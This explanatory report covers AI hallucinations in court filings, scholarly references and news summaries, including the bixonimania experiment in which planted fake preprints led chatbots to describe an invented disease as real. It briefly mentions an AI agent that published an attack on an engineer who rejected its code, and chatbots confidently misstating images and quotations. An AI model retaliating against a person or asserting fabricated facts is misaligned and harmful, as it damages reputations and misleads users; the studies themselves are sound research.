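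A rule about checking citations is more useful than a rule about particular tools. Vaquill found that ChatGPT was the tool named most often in US cases involving lawyers, but 30 to 40 cases named a product sold to lawyers. Research summarised by the UNC Law Library found that legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated in 17–33% of tests, so a lawyer who used one instead of ChatGPT would still need to read the cases it cited.

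These rules for lawyers would not have caught the errors in New Jersey and Mississippi, because the judges' own staff wrote the drafts. Neals and Wingate told Grassley that they had tightened their procedures. A stricter rule for lawyers might have helped in Georgia, but it would also have helped if the judge had looked up the two cases before signing.

### Are invented cases becoming rarer?

New cases are probably becoming less frequent, though the evidence is only months old. Charlotin's database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second and 376 from the third, according to Robert. It had 117 from the fourth quarter by late November. That is about five a day in the winter, four in the summer and two in the autumn. Ochsner reported in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* that Charlotin was finding five or six a day in December 2025.

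The newest figures will rise, because decisions take time to reach the database. It grew by 150 cases between 10 October and the publication of Robert's article on 23 November, but it had only 117 from the fourth quarter. If both counts cover the same countries, at least 33 of the added cases were decided in earlier quarters. The drop from summer to autumn is therefore partly due to this delay. The decline from the first quarter to the third is harder to explain this way, but it is modest, and the totals are still far above those of 2025. US entries involving lawyers rose from 207 in 2025 to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

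Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. This fits the Stanford finding that the newest models hardly ever invent references to scholarly works. Fear of sanctions and more careful checking before filing could have the same effect, and the database cannot be used to separate these causes. Judges may also write less often about a problem that no longer surprises them, which would lower the count even if the filings had not changed. Charlotin does not think there are many cases, "all things considered". The total of 2,334 is small compared with the millions of documents that people file in court every year, but it includes only the inventions that somebody caught.

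The errors are also changing, which makes them harder to count. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem is now often false quotations or misstatements of the law (Calvert 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). In the Delaware case, according to Brinsa, the rulings were all real. Software that looks up citations would have found every one and flagged nothing. Brinsa also reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI. The firm had a written policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

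## Invented references in research papers, and a disease that does not exist

Databases of court cases contain only the invented citations that somebody noticed. Research papers allow a better count, because software can check every reference against scholarly databases, which list most of the works that researchers cite. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references this way and estimated that four collections of papers would gain about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025.

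### An audit of 111 million references

The study covers about 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025, drawn from four collections. Three of the collections hold preprints, which are papers that researchers post online without waiting for peer review.

| Collection | Papers examined | References | Estimated hallucinated share, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% |
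| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (peer-reviewed biomedical journals) | 374,807, a 10% sample | 19.2 million | 0.27% |

PubMed Central has a low rate of hallucinated references but is so large that it accounts for nearly two-thirds of the roughly 12,700 estimated for August 2025. The total for the year assumes that the trend up to August continued until December.

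The team checked only whether each cited title exists. Software first searched for the titles in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of scholarly works, and found 95.1% of them. Many of the rest were non-academic sources, such as news articles, or titles the software had misread. The team used the model GPT-4o-mini to remove the non-academic sources, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%, and then to correct the misread titles, which cut it to 1.54%. Finally, it looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar and accepted those that had a clearly matching record or that several papers had cited.

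A real reference can go unmatched because its title is misspelled or the work is obscure, and this happened long before ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues therefore do not label any single reference as hallucinated. The unmatched share was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022, and they treat that level as the rate of ordinary error and estimate hallucination as the excess above it. For example, if 0.5% of a collection's references were unmatched in 2021 and 0.9% in 2025, the estimate for 2025 would be 0.4%.

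The share of unmatched references began to climb in 2023 and rose fastest from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. By then many researchers had been using models to polish their prose for over a year. The team suggests that the later rise came with AI search tools and AI research assistants that compile references automatically. These tools may have tempted people to hand over the whole bibliography, even though a tool that searches the web should invent fewer references than one that does not.

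Hallucination rates are markedly higher in social science and computer science, where AI-assisted writing is common, than in the other fields. Across arXiv's subfields, the correlation between estimated AI use in writing and the hallucination rate is 0.44. Individual papers with more signs of AI writing also have more unmatched references. These patterns and the timing are good evidence that language models caused most of the increase. Indexing delays alone would not explain the link with AI writing. They could have inflated the latest figures, because databases have had less time to list the newest works, but Google Scholar usually adds new papers quickly.

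Most affected papers contain only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with some unmatched references (at most a tenth of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. A small group of fraudsters producing worthless papers would have left the opposite pattern. On SSRN, the problem looks somewhat worse, since the share of heavily affected papers rose by 2 points.

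The estimate is probably too low for 2025. The check misses real titles listed with false authors or a false year. It also misses real papers cited for something they do not say, which Zhao and colleagues believe is the more common problem. The Google Scholar step accepts titles that several papers have cited, so it would count the most widely copied invented references as real. The method may also count real references as invented in highly mathematical papers and those that cite niche publications, because the works they cite are harder to match.

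A separate audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, supports the upward trend. The share of papers with fabricated references had risen more than twelvefold in a few years, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (2026).

Neither audit shows how common the problem is now. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, and the Stanford study mentioned earlier found that the newest models hardly ever invent scholarly references. In late November 2026, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a weekly list of links, suggested that such references "may be a thing of the past". Even if that is true of new papers, older papers with invented references remain in the databases.

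### Who cites invented papers, and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues also wanted to know what sort of author cites invented papers, although they could not tell which references were invented. They solved this with probabilities. Each unmatched reference from month *t* has a probability *p* of being a hallucination and a probability *q* of being an ordinary error, and the two add up to 1. If a third of that month's unmatched references are in excess of the old baseline, *p* is one third. References that the software found get zero for both. The team then fitted this equation:

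*y* = α + γ + δ + β*p* + θ*q* + ε

Here *y* is the trait being studied, such as how many papers an author had published before. The terms γ and δ adjust for field and month, θ accounts for ordinary errors, and ε is random variation. The main coefficient, β, measures how far hallucinated references differ from a matched comparison group.

Papers with hallucinated references had last authors who had published less by 2022 than comparable authors: 62% less on arXiv, 73% less on SSRN and 27% less in PubMed Central. Rates of hallucinated references were also higher among people writing alone or in small teams. This makes sense, because newcomers know the literature less well and may have no co-author who would notice a strange title.

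By 2025 these authors were publishing about as much as the comparison group. Zhao and colleagues reasonably warn that models may let inexperienced or careless researchers produce many unreliable papers. But some catching up is normal, because newcomers' output usually grows faster than that of established researchers. The main comparison group was matched by field and date rather than career stage, so it does not account for this difference.

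Hallucinated references often have invented authors too. The names in them were 22% less likely than names in real references to match an actual researcher. The researchers who did match had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references, and were somewhat more likely to have male names. This fits how models write, since famous names appear more often in the training text.

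A prominent scientist gains little from one more citation, especially to a paper nobody can find. The real references in the same papers matter more because there are many more of them. They also favoured prominent authors, which suggests that models may be steering readers towards people who are already well known. Zhao and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. An inexperienced author might cite the most famous names without a model's help.

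### Three conferences, checked by hand

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, studied far fewer papers but verified the invented references individually. They covered all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading computational linguistics conferences.

Their software picked out references that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv and compared their titles with those in four databases. It scored similarity as 1 − *d*/*m*, where *d* is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other and *m* is the length of the longer title. It flagged a reference if no title in the databases scored at least 0.9, which yielded 4,104 flagged references in 2,950 papers. The researchers themselves then searched for these references. They counted a reference as hallucinated if no such work existed, or if the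 nearest real work differed in at least two important details, such as title and authors.

The researchers confirmed at least one hallucinated reference in each of 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% to 2.59%, and reached 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the last of the six meetings. These are minimum figures, because the researchers trusted the authors in doubtful cases and did not check references to other journals and conferences.

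The two studies' percentages are not directly comparable because Zhao and colleagues count references, while Sakai and colleagues count papers. The conference papers cite about 40 works each, so a small rate of false references can affect a few percent of papers. Both studies found that the problem grew sharply by 2025 and that affected papers usually contain only a few false references. The large audit cannot identify individual invented references, while the conference study lists the affected papers but covers only one field.

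The conference study also shows how unreliable automatic checks can be. Only one in ten of the papers that the software flagged contained a hallucinated reference. Most of the others were flagged because the software misread a title or because a cited work was missing from the databases. When a paper had four or more suspect references, the software was right in about three out of four cases.

Sakai and colleagues argue that a false reference does not prove that its author used AI. One of their examples is "Distraction-based attack prompts", a nonexistent paper supposedly presented at ACL 2024. Google Scholar listed it, and at least two papers cited it. An author who copied the entry from Google Scholar would have cited an invented paper without using AI.

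### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, set out to trace how a false claim on the web gets into chatbots' answers. She and her team invented bixonimania, a condition in which blue light from screens turns the eyelids pink. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that she wanted to show her students where language models get their information.

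The experiment tests whether models repeat false claims from a source, the problem that Kalai and colleagues call "garbage in, garbage out". It cannot show how often models invent diseases themselves, because people made this one up on purpose.

In March 2024 the team published two posts on the blogging site Medium. It then uploaded two fake studies to the server Preprints.org, one on 26 April and one on 6 May. The lead author was Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, a name that roughly means "lying loser", and his university does not exist.

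The first study, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), reported that software could detect the condition with 92% accuracy, but also stated that "this entire paper is made up". Its conclusion mentioned the disease's "fictional nature", and its bibliography marked one entry as a fictional reference. The acknowledgements thanked a professor at The Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise. The paper listed its funder as the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, for "its work in advanced trickery".

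The second study, *Bixonimania* (2024), described a trial on "fifty made-up individuals". It reported the strongest effect in people with skin types Q and Z, although the standard scale runs from I to VI. Both papers gave the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is the range from green to red.

Chatbots were soon describing the disease as real. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which drew on a report in *Nature*. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. *Bixonimania*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that the search tool Perplexity also described the disease as real.

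The strength of the evidence depends on how the researchers phrased their questions. Some questions named bixonimania, and a model may accept any term that a user treats as real. Others asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Answers to these that named the disease are stronger evidence that the planted texts influenced the model, because it could hardly have produced the name otherwise. But Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and mentioned bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and talked about screens. The experiment therefore showed that a user could lead a chatbot to the fake disease, but it did not measure how many ordinary patients would have heard of it. The published accounts do not give the number of questions or the share of answers that mentioned it.

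It is also unclear how the claim reached the models. Osmanovic Thunström emphasises Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that developers use for training. Training on this archive could explain later answers but probably not those of April 2024, because preparing and training a model normally takes months. Those chatbots more likely found the planted texts by searching the web. The first preprint was online for only the last five days of April, so any answers from earlier that month must have relied on the Medium posts. The route affects how quickly the error can be corrected, because a search engine can drop a page within days, but a model trained on the claim may keep repeating it.

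One research paper is known to have cited the disease. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus*, studied 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes at a hospital in northern India. It found that patients with more severe darkening spent more time looking at screens. In discussing this result, the paper called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited the second fake study. The false claim did not affect the paper's measurements.

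Software that looks for invented references would not have caught this citation, because the fake study was online under that title. A reader would have had to open the study to spot the problem. The journal retracted the paper on 30 March 2026 after *Nature* contacted it, according to the newsletter aicentral. The retraction came 16 months after publication, not "nearly two years" as the newsletter states.

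A thread that spread widely in May 2026 also exaggerated the story, claiming that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. As aicentral points out, 40 million is OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health every day.

### How a false item can come back

The citation studies and the bixonimania experiment together suggest a loop. A paper cites an invented work, a database lists that work, a chatbot finds the entry, and another author cites the work on the chatbot's recommendation. Later models may learn about the invented work from both papers. Researchers have observed several of these steps, but nobody has followed a single item through the whole loop.

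| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A false item gets past the people who screen papers | About 79% of nonexistent references pass arXiv's moderators, Zhao and colleagues estimate | Observed |
| A database lists it as a work | Google Scholar has a growing number of entries that match no real publication | Observed |
| A chatbot retrieves it and presents it as fact | Several chatbots described bixonimania as real | Observed for the disease, inferred for invented references |
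| Another author cites it | At least two papers cite the nonexistent ACL paper; Banchhor and colleagues cite a fake study | Observed |
| That author got it from a chatbot | Osmanovic Thunström suspects this of the *Cureus* paper | Inferred |
| Later models learn it in training | Developers train models on the same open-access papers | Inferred |

Peer review does not reliably remove invented references. Zhao and colleagues found the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and 85% of the hallucinated references were still there. Rates of hallucinated references were markedly lower in the most prestigious tenth of biomedical journals and higher in the least prestigious tenth. Among the journals in between, prestige made no consistent difference.

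The inferred steps are plausible but weakly supported. Banchhor and colleagues could have found the fake study with an ordinary search and read only its abstract, where the most obvious joke is the skin types. Osmanovic Thunström also says that chatbots treated the disease as more real after a peer-reviewed paper mentioned it. That is likely, but she has not published a comparison of their answers before and after the citation.

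Errors can also recirculate without any language model. Sakai and colleagues found that a database entry for a real paper omitted its first author, and hundreds of later papers repeated mistakes in that reference. Language models add more false references and make them faster to find. The database entry may be the most worrying step, because a careful author who looks up a doubtful reference in Google Scholar could find it there and conclude that it is real.

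### The ethics of planting false papers

Osmanovic Thunström says her team consulted doctors and patients to make the project "as nondamaging as possible". The condition was mild, and anyone who opened either paper could see that it was fake. She had expected some kind of filter to keep the preprints out of the models. She warns that others might use the same method maliciously, and hopes people will care more about the ethics of spreading and manipulating information. Alex Ruani, a misinformation researcher at University College London who was not involved, called the project "a master class" in how misinformation works.

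Only people who opened the papers could see the jokes, such as the mention of Starfleet Academy, and realize that the disease was invented. Chatbot users saw a confident statement about their eyes without those jokes. The first study also stated that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis, and that most patients recover after wearing glasses that filter blue light for two weeks. Someone with an eye infection might have believed this and put off seeing a doctor, though there is no report that anyone did.

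Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, asks whether the preprints should have stayed online. They were up for almost two years. Preprints.org withdrew the second on 10 April 2026, days after the *Nature* article appeared, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". By then, a medical paper had been citing the fake study as evidence for well over a year. It is not clear when the team learned of that citation.

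The experiment was worth doing because it showed a real weakness with an example that anyone can understand. However, the team could have used a fake beetle or a fake medieval village instead of a disease to test how false information gets into the models. They could also have announced the hoax after a few months, once the chatbots had repeated it, which would probably have prevented the citation in *Cureus*. The researchers who cited the hoax there should have read their sources, but they never agreed to take part in a test.

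### What journals, conferences and preprint servers now do

arXiv has adopted one of the strictest rules. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. Hallucinated references count as such evidence, 404 Media reported, and so do stray remarks from the chatbot, such as an offer to make changes. After the ban, arXiv will take an author's work only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted it, according to the announcement quoted by FlowingData (2026). Dietterich's justification, as quoted by Research Information, is that every author who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents. The rule concerns unchecked output, so authors may still use AI.

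Sakai and colleagues had argued against this kind of penalty in January. They want conferences to give authors software that checks references before submission, and to ask for corrections when only a few references are false. They also note that conference reviewers are overworked and that nobody reliably checks whether authors make the corrections reviewers request. The ACL Anthology, which publishes these conferences' papers, does let authors correct them after publication.

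The disagreement is mainly about what a false reference proves. It shows that the author did not read the cited work, since the work doesn't exist, but the entry need not have come from a chatbot. The nonexistent ACL paper, for example, could be copied from Google Scholar. arXiv can reasonably punish people for citing works they have not read, but a year's ban is harsh for one entry copied from a trusted database. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described the threshold to CERN Courier (2026) as incontrovertible evidence of "hallucinatory AI generation", which a single false reference would not always provide.

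Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The conference study supports their doubt, because if nine out of ten flagged papers are false positives, people have to check each one before arXiv bans anyone.

*The Lancet* uses both software and editors to check for invented references. Its deputy editor, Sabine Kleinert, told National Business Daily that automated screening flags references it cannot find in databases but does not reliably detect the most convincing fakes. The journal rejects manuscripts with inappropriate hallucinated references, including those it had already accepted. It may advise institutions where the problem is common to teach their researchers how to use AI properly.

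Several Chinese journals published rules within a few days of each other in October 2026, ScienceNet (2026) reported. *Shilin*, a history journal, forbids authors to use AI-generated references they have not verified. *Science Technology and Engineering* treats fabricated references as serious misconduct. It rejects or retracts the paper and refuses all of its authors' submissions for three to five years, or permanently. It may also inform their employers and funders. Its definition of fabricated references covers real references attached to claims they do not support, and long lists of works the author never read. This is better than a definition limited to nonexistent titles because it includes errors that software misses, but editors will find those errors much harder to prove.

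Publishers have been slow to correct published papers. In November 2025 a pharmacy journal owned by Springer Nature published an article citing a nonexistent *Nature* paper, supposedly by a cofounder of Retraction Watch, a site that tracks corrections and misconduct in science. The article was still unchanged a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026). Unlike most people falsely credited with a paper, the cofounder knew about the false reference and could publicize it on the site.

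Finding fake references still depends heavily on luck and individual effort. Retraction Watch's *Wiley investigating book chapter on biodiversity for fake references* (2026) reports that Wiley is investigating a chapter in a 2024 book because an ecologist wanted to read a study it cited and could not find it. She asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation from the chapter's authors. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis is investigating an editorial about academic freedom that contained several fake references and was written by the two coeditors of one of its education journals.

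In March 2026, the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed professor Sarah Richardson to tell her about a hallucinated citation of her work, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026). Such a message takes almost no effort, and the supposed author is often the person best able to confirm that a work does not exist.

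## False news alerts, chatbot answers about the news, and invented quotations

News goes out of date quickly, so most of the people who will ever read a false item may have done so before an editor corrects it. A false reference in a research paper can stay there for years, and correcting it is still useful whenever someone finds it. A language model can also introduce an error on the reader's phone, after the newsroom has published the story.

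### Apple's summaries of news notifications

In December 2024 Apple released Apple Intelligence, its package of AI features, in the UK. One feature summarizes iPhone notifications. If several alerts from one news app pile up, the phone shows a single short summary under the app's name and logo.

The same week, some users saw a notification from BBC News that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York, had not shot himself. The BBC reported that the other two items in the summary, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. Their accuracy probably made the false item easier to believe. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment publicly.

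Shortening a headline often removes the words that limit its claim. On 21 November 2024 the New York Times reported that the International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. A screenshot posted by Ken Schwencke, a journalist at ProPublica, shows Apple's summary as "Netanyahu arrested". The summary left out the word "warrant" and so reported that the arrest had already happened, though a person can stay free for years after a court issues a warrant. The BBC could not independently verify the screenshot.

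A model can also add details that the original alert did not contain. ChannelNews' *Apple’s Controversial AI-Powered News Summaries Suspended* reports that BBC Sport readers received the summary "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish, and the story was about a different player. The word "Brazilian" presumably came from the original alert, and the model may have added the most famous name it associated with tennis. According to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025), another summary named Luke Littler the winner of the world darts final before the match had taken place. Littler later won it.

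Combining several headlines into one line also risks mixing up details from different stories. Suppose two accurate alerts read "Minister resigns over leaked emails" and "Police arrest hacker in Leeds". A model could produce "Minister arrested over leaked emails", which is false even though each part comes from one of the alerts. The errors reported from Apple's feature don't clearly include a mixture of this kind, and each could have come from a single alert.

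The programmer Simon Willison (2024) understood the summaries to come from a model of about 3 billion parameters running on the phone itself. A model that small stores less factual knowledge than the leading chatbots. Because the summaries were generated on the phone, no editor saw them before the reader did. Two BBC readers could get different summaries of the same story, depending on which other alerts were waiting on their phones. The BBC had no way of knowing whose phones had shown the false line, so it could not print a correction where the mistake had appeared, as a newspaper can.

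The summaries also did not make clear that a model had written them. A small icon marked them as grouped notifications, but they appeared under the BBC's name and logo, so readers could reasonably believe the BBC had reported that Mangione shot himself.

Apple did not respond to the BBC's complaint until January 2025, when it promised an update to make the role of AI clearer. Publishers and press groups thought this was not enough. After another faulty summary, this time of a Washington Post story, Apple switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders wanted it to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. Human headline writers could not meet that standard either, but they can be held responsible for their mistakes.

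Six months later, in July 2025, Apple restored the feature in a test version of iOS 26, the iPhone's operating system, and let users choose which categories of app to include. News summaries now appear in italics with a label naming Apple Intelligence, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* reports that the option for news also carried a red warning that summarising "may change the meaning of the original headlines". 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* confirms that the finished iOS 26 kept the summaries.

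The label largely resolves the BBC's complaint about attribution, because readers can see that Apple's software wrote the summary, but it does not make the summary more accurate. To verify the information, as Apple tells them to, users have to open the story, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

A later test suggests that the software still guesses when information is missing. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports that Apple's model invented an association in 15% of 900 deliberately ambiguous social scenarios, and that 72% of these associations followed stereotypes. The 15% figure is not an error rate for news alerts, because most headlines are clearer than these scenarios.

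### How often chatbots misstate the news

In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10% of respondents worldwide used chatbots for news, up three percentage points from a year earlier, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). Among people under 35, the figure was 16%.

The largest test of chatbots' answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audiences, and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

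Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and a problem of some kind in 81%.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
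| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The 45% includes answers whose significant problem was a lack of links or missing context, so it is not the share of answers that were false. Significant inaccuracies, including misquotations, affected 20% of answers, and the four assistants ranged only from 18% to 22%. Gemini's poor overall result therefore came mainly from its sourcing. The other three averaged about 34% for significant problems of any kind.

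Many of the inaccuracies were outdated facts rather than inventions. When asked in May 2025 who the pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis, who had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Assistants also had difficulty with the death toll of the earthquake in Myanmar because they combined articles from different days. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

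The study's design probably made the assistants look somewhat worse than they would in ordinary use. It asked them to rely on one broadcaster, which few people do and which gives a chatbot more chances to cite the wrong page. The judges also worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their content. But much of the sourcing result depends on whether a linked article contains a claim, which judges can check fairly objectively.

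The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers to the BBC's questions with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, a drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance, though the fall in significant inaccuracies, from 31% to 25%, could be. ChatGPT's accuracy did not improve, but the BBC had tested the same underlying model, GPT-4o, both times.

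The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. It was still using the 45% figure at an event in Geneva in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the models behind two of the assistants, are now several generations old. The study is good evidence about what people were reading in mid-2025, but it can't support a claim about today's assistants.

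### Asking a chatbot whether something is true

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested newer models on a harder task. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each false claim they were checking. They put the question to Grok, ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini shortly before publishing the fact check, and again once it was online. In August the charity published the results of the first five months.

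Full Fact had recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six afterwards. Of the 33 errors recorded before publication, 27 concerned pictures or videos. Several models accepted a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real, and Grok mistook a fire in Saudi Arabia for an attack on Tel Aviv. Grok was involved in 23 of the 33, ChatGPT in nine, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model tested, in seven. Full Fact did not say how many questions it had asked, so these numbers do not give an error rate.

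The second round shows that models can pick up a correction within days. Every model that had been wrong about the plane window got it right after the fact check appeared, and models often cited Full Fact's articles in their new answers. But two Gemini models still described a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission as real. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

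Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel for developers. It said that Gemini "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tested them on the Gemini website. The objection about age is fair for two of the Gemini models. The retest is less persuasive because Full Fact's articles were already online when Google ran it, so it does not show how Gemini would have answered someone who asked while a claim was still new.

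OpenAI pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. That may explain some of the errors, since a model that cannot open a link has not seen the image. But a model should decline to judge an image it has not seen, and these models called the images real or gave them false locations.

Chatbots do better on settled questions. Full Fact later asked leading models the same 22 questions, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable, and that no model repeated the central false claim on the more sensitive civic questions. Some answers used old figures or gave rules that apply in only one part of the UK.

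### Repeated falsehoods and new ones

Full Fact's list mixes repeated falsehoods, such as fake photographs accepted as real, with explanations that a chatbot made up itself.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests how often chatbots repeat false claims already in circulation. The Decoder reported that between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of responses that repeated such a claim rose from 18% to 35%, while the share that declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The share that debunked the claim must therefore have risen from 51% to 65%. Among questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%, so much of the apparent doubling occurred because chatbots no longer declined to answer.

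The other change was web search, which made chatbots more useful for some questions but also gave them access to false pages, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). In June 2025, during the conflict between Israel and Iran, a rumour spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese planes taking military aid to Iran. Six days after the rumour appeared online, NewsGuard asked 11 leading chatbots about it, and 6 repeated it as fact. British and Australian news sites had already run stories about mysterious Chinese transport planes, so a chatbot could support this answer with links to real newspapers.

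Full Fact also tested ChatGPT with a question about a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station, which some people had presented as an Iranian missile strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT wrongly answered that the video matched footage posted by the Israeli outlet N12 on 26 October 2024, and it named a street in Tel Aviv as the location. With an outlet, a date and an address, the answer looked like the work of a careful fact-checker, so a user trying to debunk the rumour could have replaced it with a different false story.

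Such answers spread easily on X, where users can ask Grok about a post and everyone reading the thread sees its reply. During India's four-day conflict with Pakistan in 2025, people who asked chatbots to verify claims got more falsehoods, according to *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025), an AFP report published in The Star.

In September 2025, the Metropolitan Police posted a video of a crowd at the "Unite the Kingdom" rally in London, and Grok told users that the footage came from an anti-lockdown protest in 2020. Others, including a newspaper columnist, repeated the claim and asked whether the police had passed off old footage as new. The force had to reply publicly that it had filmed the video in Whitehall on the afternoon of the rally. It is unclear how many people saw Grok's answer, or how many of them also saw the reply.

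Grok made a genuine video look fake, and some people who believed its answer suspected the police of deceit. This kind of error is hard for fact-checkers to anticipate because they usually start from a false claim already in circulation, and nobody had doubted this video on those grounds before Grok answered.

### How invented material gets into print

Some journalists have published material that language models made up. On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times carried a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist. They included *Tidewater Dreams*, supposedly a new novel by Isabel Allende, and *The Last Algorithm*, attributed to Andy Weir. The authors were real, and the plot descriptions suited their work.

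The newspaper got the list from King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers, and the Philadelphia Inquirer had published it too. King Features had bought it from a freelance writer, who told 404 Media that he used AI for background and had failed to check the result this time. King Features and the newspapers could each assume that somebody earlier had checked the list, and no step required anyone to look up the titles.

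Readers noticed within two days and posted photographs of the page. The Sun-Times removed the supplement from its digital edition and told subscribers it would not charge them for it. King Features stopped working with the writer. The newspaper explained its newsroom had neither produced nor approved the supplement, but readers who found it inside the Sunday paper had little reason to know that.

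Unless the reader is the person quoted, an invented quotation is harder to notice than an invented book, which a reader may try to buy. In the broadcasters' study, 12% of the 1,053 answers containing direct quotations had significant problems with those quotations. One Perplexity answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham contained two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere, and a third that changed the union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions".

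A journalist who relies on such output can publish it without meaning to deceive anyone. On Friday 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica ran an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code from an AI agent, which then published an attack on him. According to Futurism's *Drawing Lines*, Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words the article attributed to him.

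Benj Edwards, Ars Technica's senior AI reporter, who co-wrote the article, took responsibility. Briefly's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* includes his explanation that he had been working in bed with a fever and had tried to use an experimental tool based on Claude Code to "extract relevant verbatim source material". The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), also lists ChatGPT among the tools involved.

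A model can invent text when copying out quotations, just as Deloitte's staff had found it can when completing citations. An ordinary search would have exposed the problem in seconds. If a quotation comes from a written source, the reporter can paste it into the search box and see whether the same words come up.

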